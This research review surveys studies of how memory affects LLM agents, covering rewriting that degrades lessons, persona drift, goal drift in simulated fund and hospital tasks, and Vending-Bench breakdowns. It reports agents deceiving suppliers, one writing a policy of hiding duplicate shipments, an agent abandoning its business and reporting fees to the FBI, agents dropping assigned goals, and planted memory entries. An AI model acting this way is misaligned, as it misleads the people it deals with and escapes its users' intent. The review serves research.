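The wrong memory can get credit even when the verdict on a task is accurate. *MEMOIR* (2026) proposes raising the importance of memories that an agent used in successful runs, and acknowledges that a biased or harmful memory could gain importance by repeatedly appearing in them. If the database agent retrieves a gloomy note before a migration that would have succeeded anyway, the note gets part of the credit for the success.

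### How a remark becomes a trait

Summaries can change an agent's memory without any mistake in the original record. Suppose the database agent's log is rewritten three times:

1. "Paused twice on Tuesday because the backup hadn't finished."
2. "Paused repeatedly during a migration."
3. "Tends to pause during migrations."
4. "Is cautious by nature."

The first rewrite drops the reason, the next describes one day's behavior as a habit, and the last describes the habit as a character trait. If the agent reads this profile before every job, it may start pausing when nothing is wrong, and its new logs will seem to confirm the description.

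This example is invented, but Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found a similar change in a test conversation. Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive social network. The stored memory was that she was "actively building" the academy with the network's support. Liu and Zhao checked 391 stored memories against their source conversations and found that 78 were unsupported or contradicted.

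Over four rounds of rewriting, the share of memories that confused plans, possibilities and facts rose from 15.8% to 78.1% when Gemma wrote them, and from 12.0% to 92.6% when Qwen did. The set of memories and some of the settings also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

An agent can store its own suggestions as facts about the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal assistants had stored after long conversations. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information. For example, if an assistant suggests a cautious investment plan and the user changes the subject, the assistant may later remember the user as a cautious investor.

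An agent's instructions can make entries in its memory hard to remove. In a pilot for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model updated a user profile that included personality traits. The researchers told it to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which they say mirrors how deployed systems favour keeping information. If a profile described a user as "cautious by nature", one bold decision wouldn't directly contradict that, so the label would probably stay.

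Summaries can lose important details. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which might survive one round of compression but disappear by the third because it came up only once. The agent could then still have a vague belief that it is careful, without the specific rule that made it safe.

### What repeated rewriting does to useful lessons

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested whether rewriting could degrade a memory built entirely from correct material (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, 2026). They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve without memory and had it turn them into lessons. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round.

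They then ran a larger set of 33 puzzles ten times. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten. A further experiment changed what the model could see or do as it updated its notes:

| How the model updated its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but didn't edit them | 64.0% |
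| Only added notes, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept full records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The two versions that only added notes are the most relevant to a feedback loop. Hiding the old notes raised accuracy by 20 points, so old notes were making new ones worse even though the model couldn't edit them. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but preventing it while leaving the old notes visible raised accuracy by only 6.8 points.

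More capable models had the problem too. When a coding agent running on GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, its accuracy peaked at 80% and fell to 68% by step 400, below the 78% it achieved without memory. With Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy fell from 58% to 48%, still above the 40% it achieved without memory.

Rewriting can also correct an unfair conclusion. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes a run in which an agent in the household benchmark used up its allowed actions searching for an apple and a potato. After the agent found both kinds of object in later tasks, its updated memory recorded the number of actions that searching took as the reason for the early failures. The database agent's view of itself might improve in the same way after a few successful migrations, if it was still willing to attempt them.

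Access to the original record seems to help. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of agents in which each passed only a short account of its experience to the next. After eight agents, a chain performed about as well as a single agent did after four attempts. When an agent that could read the full record wrote the same kind of account, it recovered most of what the chain had lost.

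### Entries from outside

An outsider can also plant false or harmful entries in an agent's store. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* separates this from the Echo Gap because the original error comes from someone else, but reuse can worsen both problems. Once the agent acts on a planted entry, it may save a record of what it did and later summarise that record as a lesson. Deleting the planted entry would then leave the lesson, which would look like something the agent had learned from experience.

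## Drift in persona

A persona usually starts as a description in an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives first. The memory store then fills with records of how the agent has behaved, which can differ from the description. For example, the database agent's prompt might describe it as decisive while three weeks of notes show it hesitating.

Researchers have shown that stored memories can change an agent's persona, and there is some evidence that the change can persist after its original cause is gone. They have not yet shown that this drift reinforces itself, with each change producing memories that cause a larger one.

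### Swapping memories between agents

The most direct evidence comes from moving one agent's memories into another. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated society of 50 agents, each with a fixed persona and a memory store it wrote itself. The agents had no task and chose whom to talk to, using public posts, private messages or group chats.

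In one version of this society, the researchers added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then gave that agent's memories to saved copies of 20 ordinary agents without changing the copies' personas. For comparison, they combined the authoritarian persona with each ordinary agent's memories. Every copy completed 40 personality tasks, which produced 105 measures. On the researchers' scale, 0 is the average ordinary agent and 1 is the authoritarian agent at its most extreme.

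| Persona | Memories | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Ordinary agents score 0.19 rather than 0 because individual agents differ from the average. From that baseline, the authoritarian memories moved an agent about 59% of the way to the authoritarian agent, and the authoritarian persona moved it about 53%. Memories had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022). But the same authoritarian agent was the donor in every pair, so the relative effects of memory and persona could differ with another donor.

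This experiment shows change, but it doesn't show that an agent's experiences move it away from its own persona. The authoritarian agent had written its memories while following an authoritarian persona, so its memory store was partly a second copy of that persona. An agent that keeps its own memories will usually have a store that matches its persona, which might make the persona more stable.

Alisch and colleagues also swapped agents' memories inside the running society, this time along with their conversation histories. By the end of the original run, the authoritarian agent had stopped acting on the platforms. An ordinary agent given its memories and conversations also did nothing there for the next 24 hours, while an unaltered copy took 49 actions. The reverse swap got the authoritarian agent to act again, but only four times. The conversation history may explain much of this, because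 language models tend to continue the pattern of the text they are given.

Another swap exchanged the memories and conversations of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, and the rest of the society adapted to the change. In an unaltered run, Leonard's regular contact Mary sent Leonard 574 messages. After the swap, Mary sent none to Leonard and 30 to Jacquelynn, who now had Leonard's memories. A persona change could sustain itself this way, since other agents' messages can also end up in memory. The researchers didn't test whether Mary's messages made Jacquelynn still more like Leonard.

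The agents' ordinary fluctuations show no sign of runaway growth. The researchers scored the emotions and traits in each agent's written reasoning and used the scores to predict its behaviour over the following hours. After they subtracted each agent's averages, the scores lost half their predictive power about every 60 to 90 minutes. A self-reinforcing state should have lasted longer. However, this method could miss an agent that entered such a state early and stayed in it, because the state would be part of its average.

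### Restoring the old self-description

If an agent's memories contain a copy of a persona, restoring the original prompt may not undo a change in persona. Tallam tested this in the experiment described in the first section by making an agent's careful self-description more decisive and later restoring the original. The five tasks were questions about workplace matters such as a suspicious payment and an urgent fix to a live system. GPT-4.1-mini answered them, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers on several scales.

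| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Edited | Built up under the edited description | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Original, restored | Built up under the edited description | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

About two-thirds of the shift in decisive style remained after the restoration, as did 94% of the shift in thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. The judge's rating of how well the answers fitted the agent's current self-description fell from 7.0 to 3.6.

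This is evidence of persistence but hardly of self-reinforcement. Under the edited description, the memories lowered thoroughness by an average of another 0.6 points and raised the bias to action by an average of 0.4, but these are total changes of only three points and two points across five tasks.

The persistence may also be a response to users, who repeatedly expressed a preference for speed and confidence while the agent was building up its memories. An agent that remembers what its users want and acts on it is arguably working as intended. A fairer test would give another copy the same requests under the original description. If that copy became just as decisive, the edit would not be the cause.

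Tallam ran a second test on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and no judge. It measured the distance between the embedding of each answer and that of an answer given under the original description. After the original description was restored, the average distances were 0.149 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.145 for Claude. With the edited description and no memories, they were 0.153 and 0.130, so restoring the description seemed to achieve almost nothing.

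But the memories in this test were 50 general technical questions and answers that Tallam supplied, and they had nothing to do with being decisive, so any extra text might have had the same effect. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters originally and 575 after the restoration, so the brief stored answers may have encouraged brief replies. Tallam acknowledges the problem and plans a larger study that includes neutral filler text of the same length.

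### Agents that rewrite their own profiles

Some agents can edit their own self-descriptions. In *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi et al., 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 played 25 characters, from deeply helpful to ruthless, in a desert where they needed water to survive. Each character had an original profile that never changed and a current profile it could rewrite. When the importance scores of a character's new memories added up to a set threshold, the model reread both profiles and some of the most important memories, then decided whether to revise the current profile.

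This design forms a loop because every decision prompt includes the current profile, decisions lead to new memories, and memories can lead to a new profile.

Over nine runs of up to 300 steps, the characters added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. The largest group, 27, concerned self-deception. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another, Hale, rewrote its profile five times in one run without completing a trade, and eventually described itself as capable of self-deception.

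Hale's sequence looks like a loop, but the model may write this way whatever happens to the character. Its training favours honesty, and a prompt that shows it an old and a current profile may suggest that it ought to have changed. Ng and colleagues say they need a control without assigned personas to separate these explanations, which they haven't run. If agents without assigned personas also promised to stop deceiving themselves, the promises would be poor evidence of persona drift.

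The ruthless characters' moral improvement was also smaller than it first appeared. In one run, they added a net nine boundaries, but after the researchers merged near-duplicates and sorted the rest by meaning, the net gain in boundaries that protected others was one. In a separate test of the reflection threshold, only 8 of 75 profiles changed. Characters also died when their water ran out, which limited the number of revisions. In six of the nine longer runs, Hale died before reflecting.

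MicroVerse shows change in what agents write about themselves. Its characters could break their own stated boundaries, so researchers could compare what the characters said with what they did. But Ng and colleagues haven't yet tested whether a rewritten profile predicts different behaviour, or whether one revision makes another more likely. They could test the latter by undoing a revision in one copy of a character and leaving it in place in another.

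### Traits that learn from experience

In *Towards Human-Like Interaction*, Lan (2026) stored personality as numbers that experience could change, which makes it easier to separate a change in persona from an accumulation of memories. One version of the agent updated its memories and long-term traits, while another updated its memories in the same way but kept its traits frozen. Lan gave both versions four starting personalities and put them through 12 events over 36 simulated days. Three kinds of environment and two further versions for comparison brought the total to 48 simulated histories.

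In an environment of steady cooperation, ratings for responsible planning rose 0.333 points more in the learning version than in the frozen one, on a scale from 1 to 5. In an environment of betrayal and accountability, the difference was 0.250 points. Each figure averages only four starting personalities, but the learning version gained more in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. Updating the traits seems to have changed behaviour beyond what the memories did.

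The drift in the traits themselves did not accelerate. Under steady cooperation, average agreeableness and conscientiousness rose by 0.030 in each of the first two periods, then by 0.025 and 0.015. An agent that started with a trait at 0.80 ended at 0.88, while one that started at 0.20 ended at 0.32, so the gap between them shrank from 0.60 to 0.56. If each agent's disposition had been reinforcing itself, the gap should have grown.

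The experiment shows change, but it is weak evidence against a loop because its design ruled one out. A fixed rule limited each trait to a change of 0.03 per period. Both versions also received equivalent events whatever they did, so a suspicious agent couldn't provoke the hostility that would have confirmed its suspicions.

A version with only a persona prompt and a record of the conversation looked more like a spiral. In an environment with four brief shocks, its stress rose and then fell during recovery by only 8% of that rise, compared with 66% to 68% for the other versions. Lan classified all 48 of its actions there as self-protective detachment. But these included its actions at the first event, before any shock, so accumulated bad experiences can't explain why it became detached.

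### Drift during long coding sessions

An agent's manner can also change within a single session, even when no separate memory store is involved. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of people using AI coding tools. They copied each conversation at various points and asked the model in the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might choose Python and explain why.

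Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated from 0 to 3 how closely each answer matched the usual manner of an AI assistant. To control for context length, the researchers compared each model's rating after a real session with its rating after meaningless filler text of the same length. For one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of the 23 models tested scored at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after the filler. Among the models tested throughout the session, the largest drop was 0.83 points, and one model scored 0.15 points higher. Claude Opus 4.1 barely changed, but it had scored only 0.88 after the filler, which left it less room to fall.

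A self-reinforcing change should grow as the session goes on. Across the full set of sessions, the change was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect. In the 23-model comparison, most models were reading a transcript that another model had written. These results suggest that the models were reacting to coding text in general, not to a build-up of their own behaviour.

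Coding tools handle very long sessions through compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Compaction neither reset the model's manner nor made the drift worse, even though a summary can leave out the original instructions. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the ±0.08 range that the researchers had chosen in advance to count as no meaningful change. That makes sense if coding text of any kind produces the shift, since a summary of coding work is also coding text.

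The measured size of the drift depends very much on which model judges it. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of only 0.165 points, and judges from five model families disagreed on whether it was positive or negative. They agreed better on which models drifted more. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

Models could change in manner without abandoning their assigned objectives. When they continued the same coding task, the session's text made their next tool calls somewhat more accurate, probably because it contained the relevant file names and error messages.

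Ding and colleagues reversed most of the change with an "anchor", an exchange of about 78 tokens. One message reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and another gave an example of a brief, correctly formatted answer. The anchor brought nearly all the models close to the top score. In tests with Claude Sonnet 5, its effect lasted for at least 100 further assistant messages and was 0.91 points larger than that of a placebo exchange with the same structure.

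However, the anchor supplied the answers to some of the test questions. A model that has just read that it has no preferences can say so without recovering its old character. On separate tests of formatting instructions, the anchor improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, no more than the placebo did. The drift is therefore persistent within a session but easy to override, at least on the questions the anchor addresses.

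### Falling back to the default assistant

The models in those coding sessions drifted away from their usual assistant manner. An agent with a custom persona can instead drift towards the character that the model acquired in training. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a case of this in a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent's software regularly sent it automated "heartbeat" messages, prompting it to check whether anything needed doing. In February 2026, after a series of these messages, its user said hello on the chat service Discord. The agent replied as though Paul were someone else and denied that it could send messages on Discord.

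A software fault caused this failure. The software sent the persona when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed, even though the conversation history was still there. Fraile Navarro at first suspected a feedback loop, with each routine exchange making the next reply less like Paul. But when the persona stayed in the system prompt, 46 attempts to reproduce the failure, including a replay of the original conversation, were all unsuccessful.

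In a controlled experiment, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong when the persona was present only at the start, compared with none of 20 when it was present throughout. The number of heartbeats made little difference, as all ten sessions went wrong after a single heartbeat and all ten did after 15. Putting the persona back in the prompt restored Paul in ten out of ten sessions. The change therefore did not build up with repetition, and it was reversed when its cause was removed.

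Tallam's agent, by contrast, kept most of its new behaviour after its original description returned. This may be because its memories favoured quick, confident answers, while the heartbeats contained little about any persona. When the last exchange before the persona disappeared was a conversation with a person and contained many details about Paul, the Paul agent stayed in character in all 20 sessions. This fits the experience-following seen in other agents.

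An agent could sound normal again without having returned to its Paul persona. When the user contradicted the agent, 13 of the 37 affected sessions went back to ordinary conversation. Fraile Navarro later asked 18 agents that had apparently recovered who was speaking. Only one answered as Paul, and the others identified themselves as Claude. With the persona still in the prompt, 17 out of 17 answered as Paul. These results come from one model and one software system, but they suggest that someone reading an agent's logs could easily miss the change in persona.

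A pull towards the model's trained character is a serious alternative to any explanation of drift based on memory. It can move an agent steadily away from its assigned persona and leave records that look like evidence of self-reinforcing drift. The ruthless MicroVerse characters that promised to be more honest may be an example.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving agents personas on opposite sides of the model's default, such as one unusually timid and one unusually bold. If the agents drift towards the default, their personas would become more alike, even without memory retrieval. If a self-reinforcing memory loop causes the drift, their personas would move further apart, but only while the agents could retrieve their own records.

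## Drift in goals and actions

An agent's actions can move away from the objective its user gave it even if the way it talks stays the same. Researchers can measure this more directly than a change of persona, because they can count what the agent buys, orders or switches off. There is now good evidence that a record of past behaviour can lead some models to depart from their goals. But in the experiments that show this most clearly, the researchers chose the record, so the agent's own state played no part in selecting it.

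### A fund manager under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models each manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while the environment pushed towards a competing one, such as profit. Every stock served one goal or the other. Pension funds emailed complaints about returns, and news stories praised rival firms, but nobody directly told the agent to change its goal.

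The researchers measured drift in two ways:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that fit its goal, measured in a calm baseline run ($b$) and in the test run ($e$). If the share falls from 80% to 60%, drift through action is 0.2. $\psi$ is the share of the final portfolio that still serves the wrong goal, so drift through inaction measures the agent's failure to sell.

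All four models drifted under pressure when the goal was stated plainly. Drift through action reached 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences to say that this was the agent's only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. Agents drifted more after longer profit phases, and they were worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of earlier trading in the context, though it sometimes kept a few old holdings.

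To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues altered the record of the profit phase. Replacing it with a single token repeated to the same length mostly produced much less drift, so length alone didn't cause it. They then replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of replies replaced. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of earlier turns. But a model that copies random strings can't use the trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score whatever its goal. Most correlations with the original drift were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

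Two features of the test could make drift appear to reinforce itself through memory. The action score covers all trading so far, so a sudden change in behaviour looks gradual. With equal budgets and a perfect baseline, an agent that buys only the right stocks for five quarters and then only the wrong ones scores 0.5 after ten quarters, 0.75 after 20 and 0.83 after 30, although its behaviour changed only once. Once the agent had drifted, the researchers also sent it news stories praising the fund's direction, which created a real feedback loop through the news rather than through the agent's memory.

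### Taking over a drifted account

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models and a score that describes only the current portfolio:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S_t - M_t}{B_t}$$

$S_t$ is the amount in stocks that fit the goal, $M_t$ is the amount in stocks that don't, and $B_t$ is the total budget. A portfolio with 70% in stocks that fit the goal and 30% in stocks that don't scores 0.3, and the score returns to zero as soon as the agent fully corrects itself.

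The newer models came from the GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 families. They were told to maximise profit and showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure to care about emissions. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted during its own 30 quarters, and continued the pressure for another ten quarters.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the pressure when they started fresh, but now their trades generally increased the drift. Models that reason before answering did better, but the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the correct goal and failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

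This is the closest test of whether a record of past behaviour can make an agent drift. Some models drifted when given the record but not under pressure alone. However, every takeover in the test continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so the test covers only one record.

Besides the text, the new manager inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks. In a version with a temporary goal that lasted 32 quarters, most models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The models that kept the old stocks may still have recovered their goal. The wording of the prompt also mattered, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

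Unsold stock can't explain why Qwen3 and Gemini made the drift worse, but praise might, because this version of the test also rewarded drift with approving messages. Researchers could separate these influences by giving one copy of a model the drifted history with a clean portfolio, giving another copy a clean history with the drifted portfolio, and praising neither.

Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency department, where agents were assigned to see insured patients before uninsured ones but were pressured to see the sickest first. Among the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3 still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task helped. A queue is also easier to correct than a portfolio, since an agent only has to sort it again.

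The researchers also tested how models respond to their own history. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3 and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude when it could reason first. The researchers had suspected that models might follow their own past output more closely than another model's, but the test can't show that because each model saw only its own history.

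A persistent agent that retrieves a long log of drifted work is in much the same position as these successors. But the successors always had the log in context, whereas in a full feedback loop the drift would also make the agent more likely to retrieve it.

### Preferences that leak into tool settings

Stored text can also change how an agent carries out a task without changing the task. Dabas and colleagues (discussed in the first section) tested this with 105 professional scenarios. In one, a stored memory that the user skims novels led a model to choose a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue.

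For each scenario, the researchers listed the settings that mattered, $P^*$, and counted those that became worse than they had been without any memories, $D$. They did this with neutral memories ($n$) and with biased ones ($b$):

$$r_n = \frac{|D_n|}{|P^*|}, \qquad r_b = \frac{|D_b|}{|P^*|}, \qquad \Delta = r_b - r_n$$

The difference $\Delta$ is the excess degradation. If a task has four important settings, and biased memories worsen two of them while neutral memories worsen none, $\Delta$ is 0.5. Subtracting the neutral rate removes the effect of having extra text in the prompt.

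| Model | Neutral memories | Biased memories | Excess degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

In those tests, the researchers put the memories straight into the prompt. They also had a simulated user mention the same preferences in conversation, and let one of three memory frameworks decide what to store and retrieve. The excess degradation was somewhat smaller but still large:

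| How the memories reached the model | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Mem0 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| MemPalace | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| SimpleMem | 0.36 | 0.68 |

The frameworks often dropped the personal context of a remark and stored it as a general instruction, much as repeated summaries can turn one day's caution into a character trait. The researchers made this more likely by telling the simulated user to phrase each habit as a lasting trait that would survive summarising.

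A small share of biased memories could be enough to cause drift. In the 21 scenarios about impatience, Dabas and colleagues kept the number of memories fixed and varied how many were biased. With no biased memories, both models tested had a degradation rate of 0.07. When a quarter were biased, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose to 0.88, close to the 0.89 it reached when all were biased. GPT-5.4's rate rose steadily, reaching 0.31 when all were biased.

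Gemini seems to treat the trait as present or absent. One or two impatient memories are enough for it to infer that the user likes things done quickly, and further examples add nothing. If retrieval worked this way in a memory loop, a slight bias that brought back a single matching record could have nearly the full effect at once, leaving little to amplify. An agent like GPT-5.4 would change less at first, but each additional record could push it further, so it has more room for gradual, self-reinforcing drift.

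These figures show how badly memories can affect a model rather than how often they do, because the researchers refined the scenarios over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove that overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of its excess degradation and GPT-5.4 showed 41%. The researchers also flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools as vulnerable to the same drift, then produced it in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others.

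Every test was a single tool call, so nothing the agent did became a new memory. If an agent saved an impatient setting as a successful example, that example would be harder to dismiss later than a remark about novels, because it would come from the same kind of work. This second step is plausible, but nobody measured it here.

### Breakdowns at the vending machine

Longer simulations give agents time to act on their own mistakes. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. At each step, the agent saw the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It could also keep notes in a scratchpad, a table of named entries and a database that it searched by similarity.

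Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, while a person who played once ended with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually because of a small misunderstanding. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived on the morning of its delivery date, tried to restock too early and got an error. Instead of waiting a few hours, it announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and cut the refund deadline from 30 days to one second. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked the stockroom only once, before the delivery.

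These runs do contain a loop. Because the agent believed that the goods were missing, it stopped looking for them, so nothing corrected the belief. But the loop may not have depended on the memory store. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long note each day, even recording whether the day had been good or bad, but never read the notes back. Its own alarmed emails were still in its recent history, and each day's fee was more bad news.

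A full context can't fully explain why the models stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped an average of 51 days after its context filled, while Haiku stopped an average of 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

Not every breakdown was permanent. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then began narrating its own story, in which it reread a delivery email and noticed that the email had arrived after it tried to restock. It filled the machine and made some sales.

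Those models are now old. Epoch AI's guide, *Vending-Bench 2*, describes the successor benchmark as a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, the company behind both benchmarks, reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 on average. GPT-6 Sol finished with about $14,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200, Grok 4.7 with about $10,500 and Claude Opus 5.5 with about $9,200.

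Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $63,000 for a strong human strategy, so models have plenty of room to improve. Still, a model that regularly abandoned its business in the first month could hardly average $10,000. The leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives Claude Opus 5 a margin of ±$2,094, about twice that of GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that some models remain less consistent than others. Final balances can't explain why, and *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending businesses, makes the same point about outcome scores in general.

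The September post also reports that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Deception can serve the benchmark's goal of making as much money as possible, so this isn't goal drift. But Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and if an agent saves and rereads such a policy, one dishonest choice could become a habit.

### The case for a bounded level

If drift fed on itself, it should grow as an interaction continues. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it didn't. They measured divergence, $D_t$, by comparing a model's probabilities for each next token with those of GPT-4.1, which had the original goal in its prompt. Their model of drift is:

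$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

The function $g$ is the systematic change from one turn to the next, $\eta_t$ is limited random noise, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If $g$ is negative whenever divergence is high, divergence falls back towards a stable level, and noise keeps it moving around that level.

In one task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed harder each turn for a chattier style. In another, they played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard. Divergence fluctuated within a band in both. In the customer task, reminders of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the average divergence and raised the ratings that another model gave for keeping to the goal, from 1 to 5:

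| Model | Divergence | With reminders | Rating | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The change in manner that Ding and colleagues found in long coding sessions didn't build up either, and the newer fund managers kept to their goal for 30 quarters when they started with a clean history. For current models in ordinary use, it seems to me better to assume by default that drift will level off or never start than that it will keep growing.

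The evidence for a force that pulls models back is weaker. To find one, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the changes between turns:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

A negative $b$ means high divergence tends to fall, and $D^*$ is the level at which divergence stops changing on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, so $D^*$ was 20.4. But $b$ would be about −1 even if every turn's divergence were an independent random draw, because an unusually high draw is usually followed by a lower one. The fitted values of $b$ for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B were −0.96 and −1.05. These values are consistent with divergence staying within a bounded range, but they do not show that anything pulls it back into that range.

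The fits are also fragile. Eight turns give only seven turn-to-turn changes to fit, and the published rank correlations are all consistent with seven data points. With reminders, $b$ for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44. Taken literally, this would multiply any distance from the stable level by −1.44 each turn, so the swings would grow instead of settling. The fitted level for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although its average divergence in the customer task fell.

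GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the model it was helping to measure. If that conversation had gone off course and pulled both models in the same direction, the divergence between them could stay constant while both drifted. None of these conversations carried memories into another session, where a persistent agent's loop would have time to operate.

### Telling a bounded level from a loop

Drift that has leveled off may still be self-reinforcing, because a self-reinforcing loop can also settle at a stable level. Researchers would learn more by starting copies of an agent at different levels of divergence. Suppose divergence settles at 10 and each turn removes a fifth of the remaining distance to that level. Copies that start at 0 and 20 will be at about 8.3 and 11.7 after eight turns, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 to 3.4. In a self-reinforcing loop, copies that start on opposite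 sides of the tipping point would move apart and settle at different levels.

The fund manager experiment comes closest to this test. Under the same kind of pressure, Qwen3 stayed near zero drift when it started without drift, and stayed off course when it had already drifted. This could mean that drift has two stable levels, but a slow recovery would look much the same over ten quarters.

Temporary reminders can also test whether drift has one stable level or two. If there is one, drift should return to it after the reminders stop. If there are two, a strong enough reminder could move the agent to the better one, where it would stay. Dongre and colleagues saw divergence drop after reminders and, in some cases, rise again later, which fits a single level better. Their runs were too short to show where divergence would have settled.

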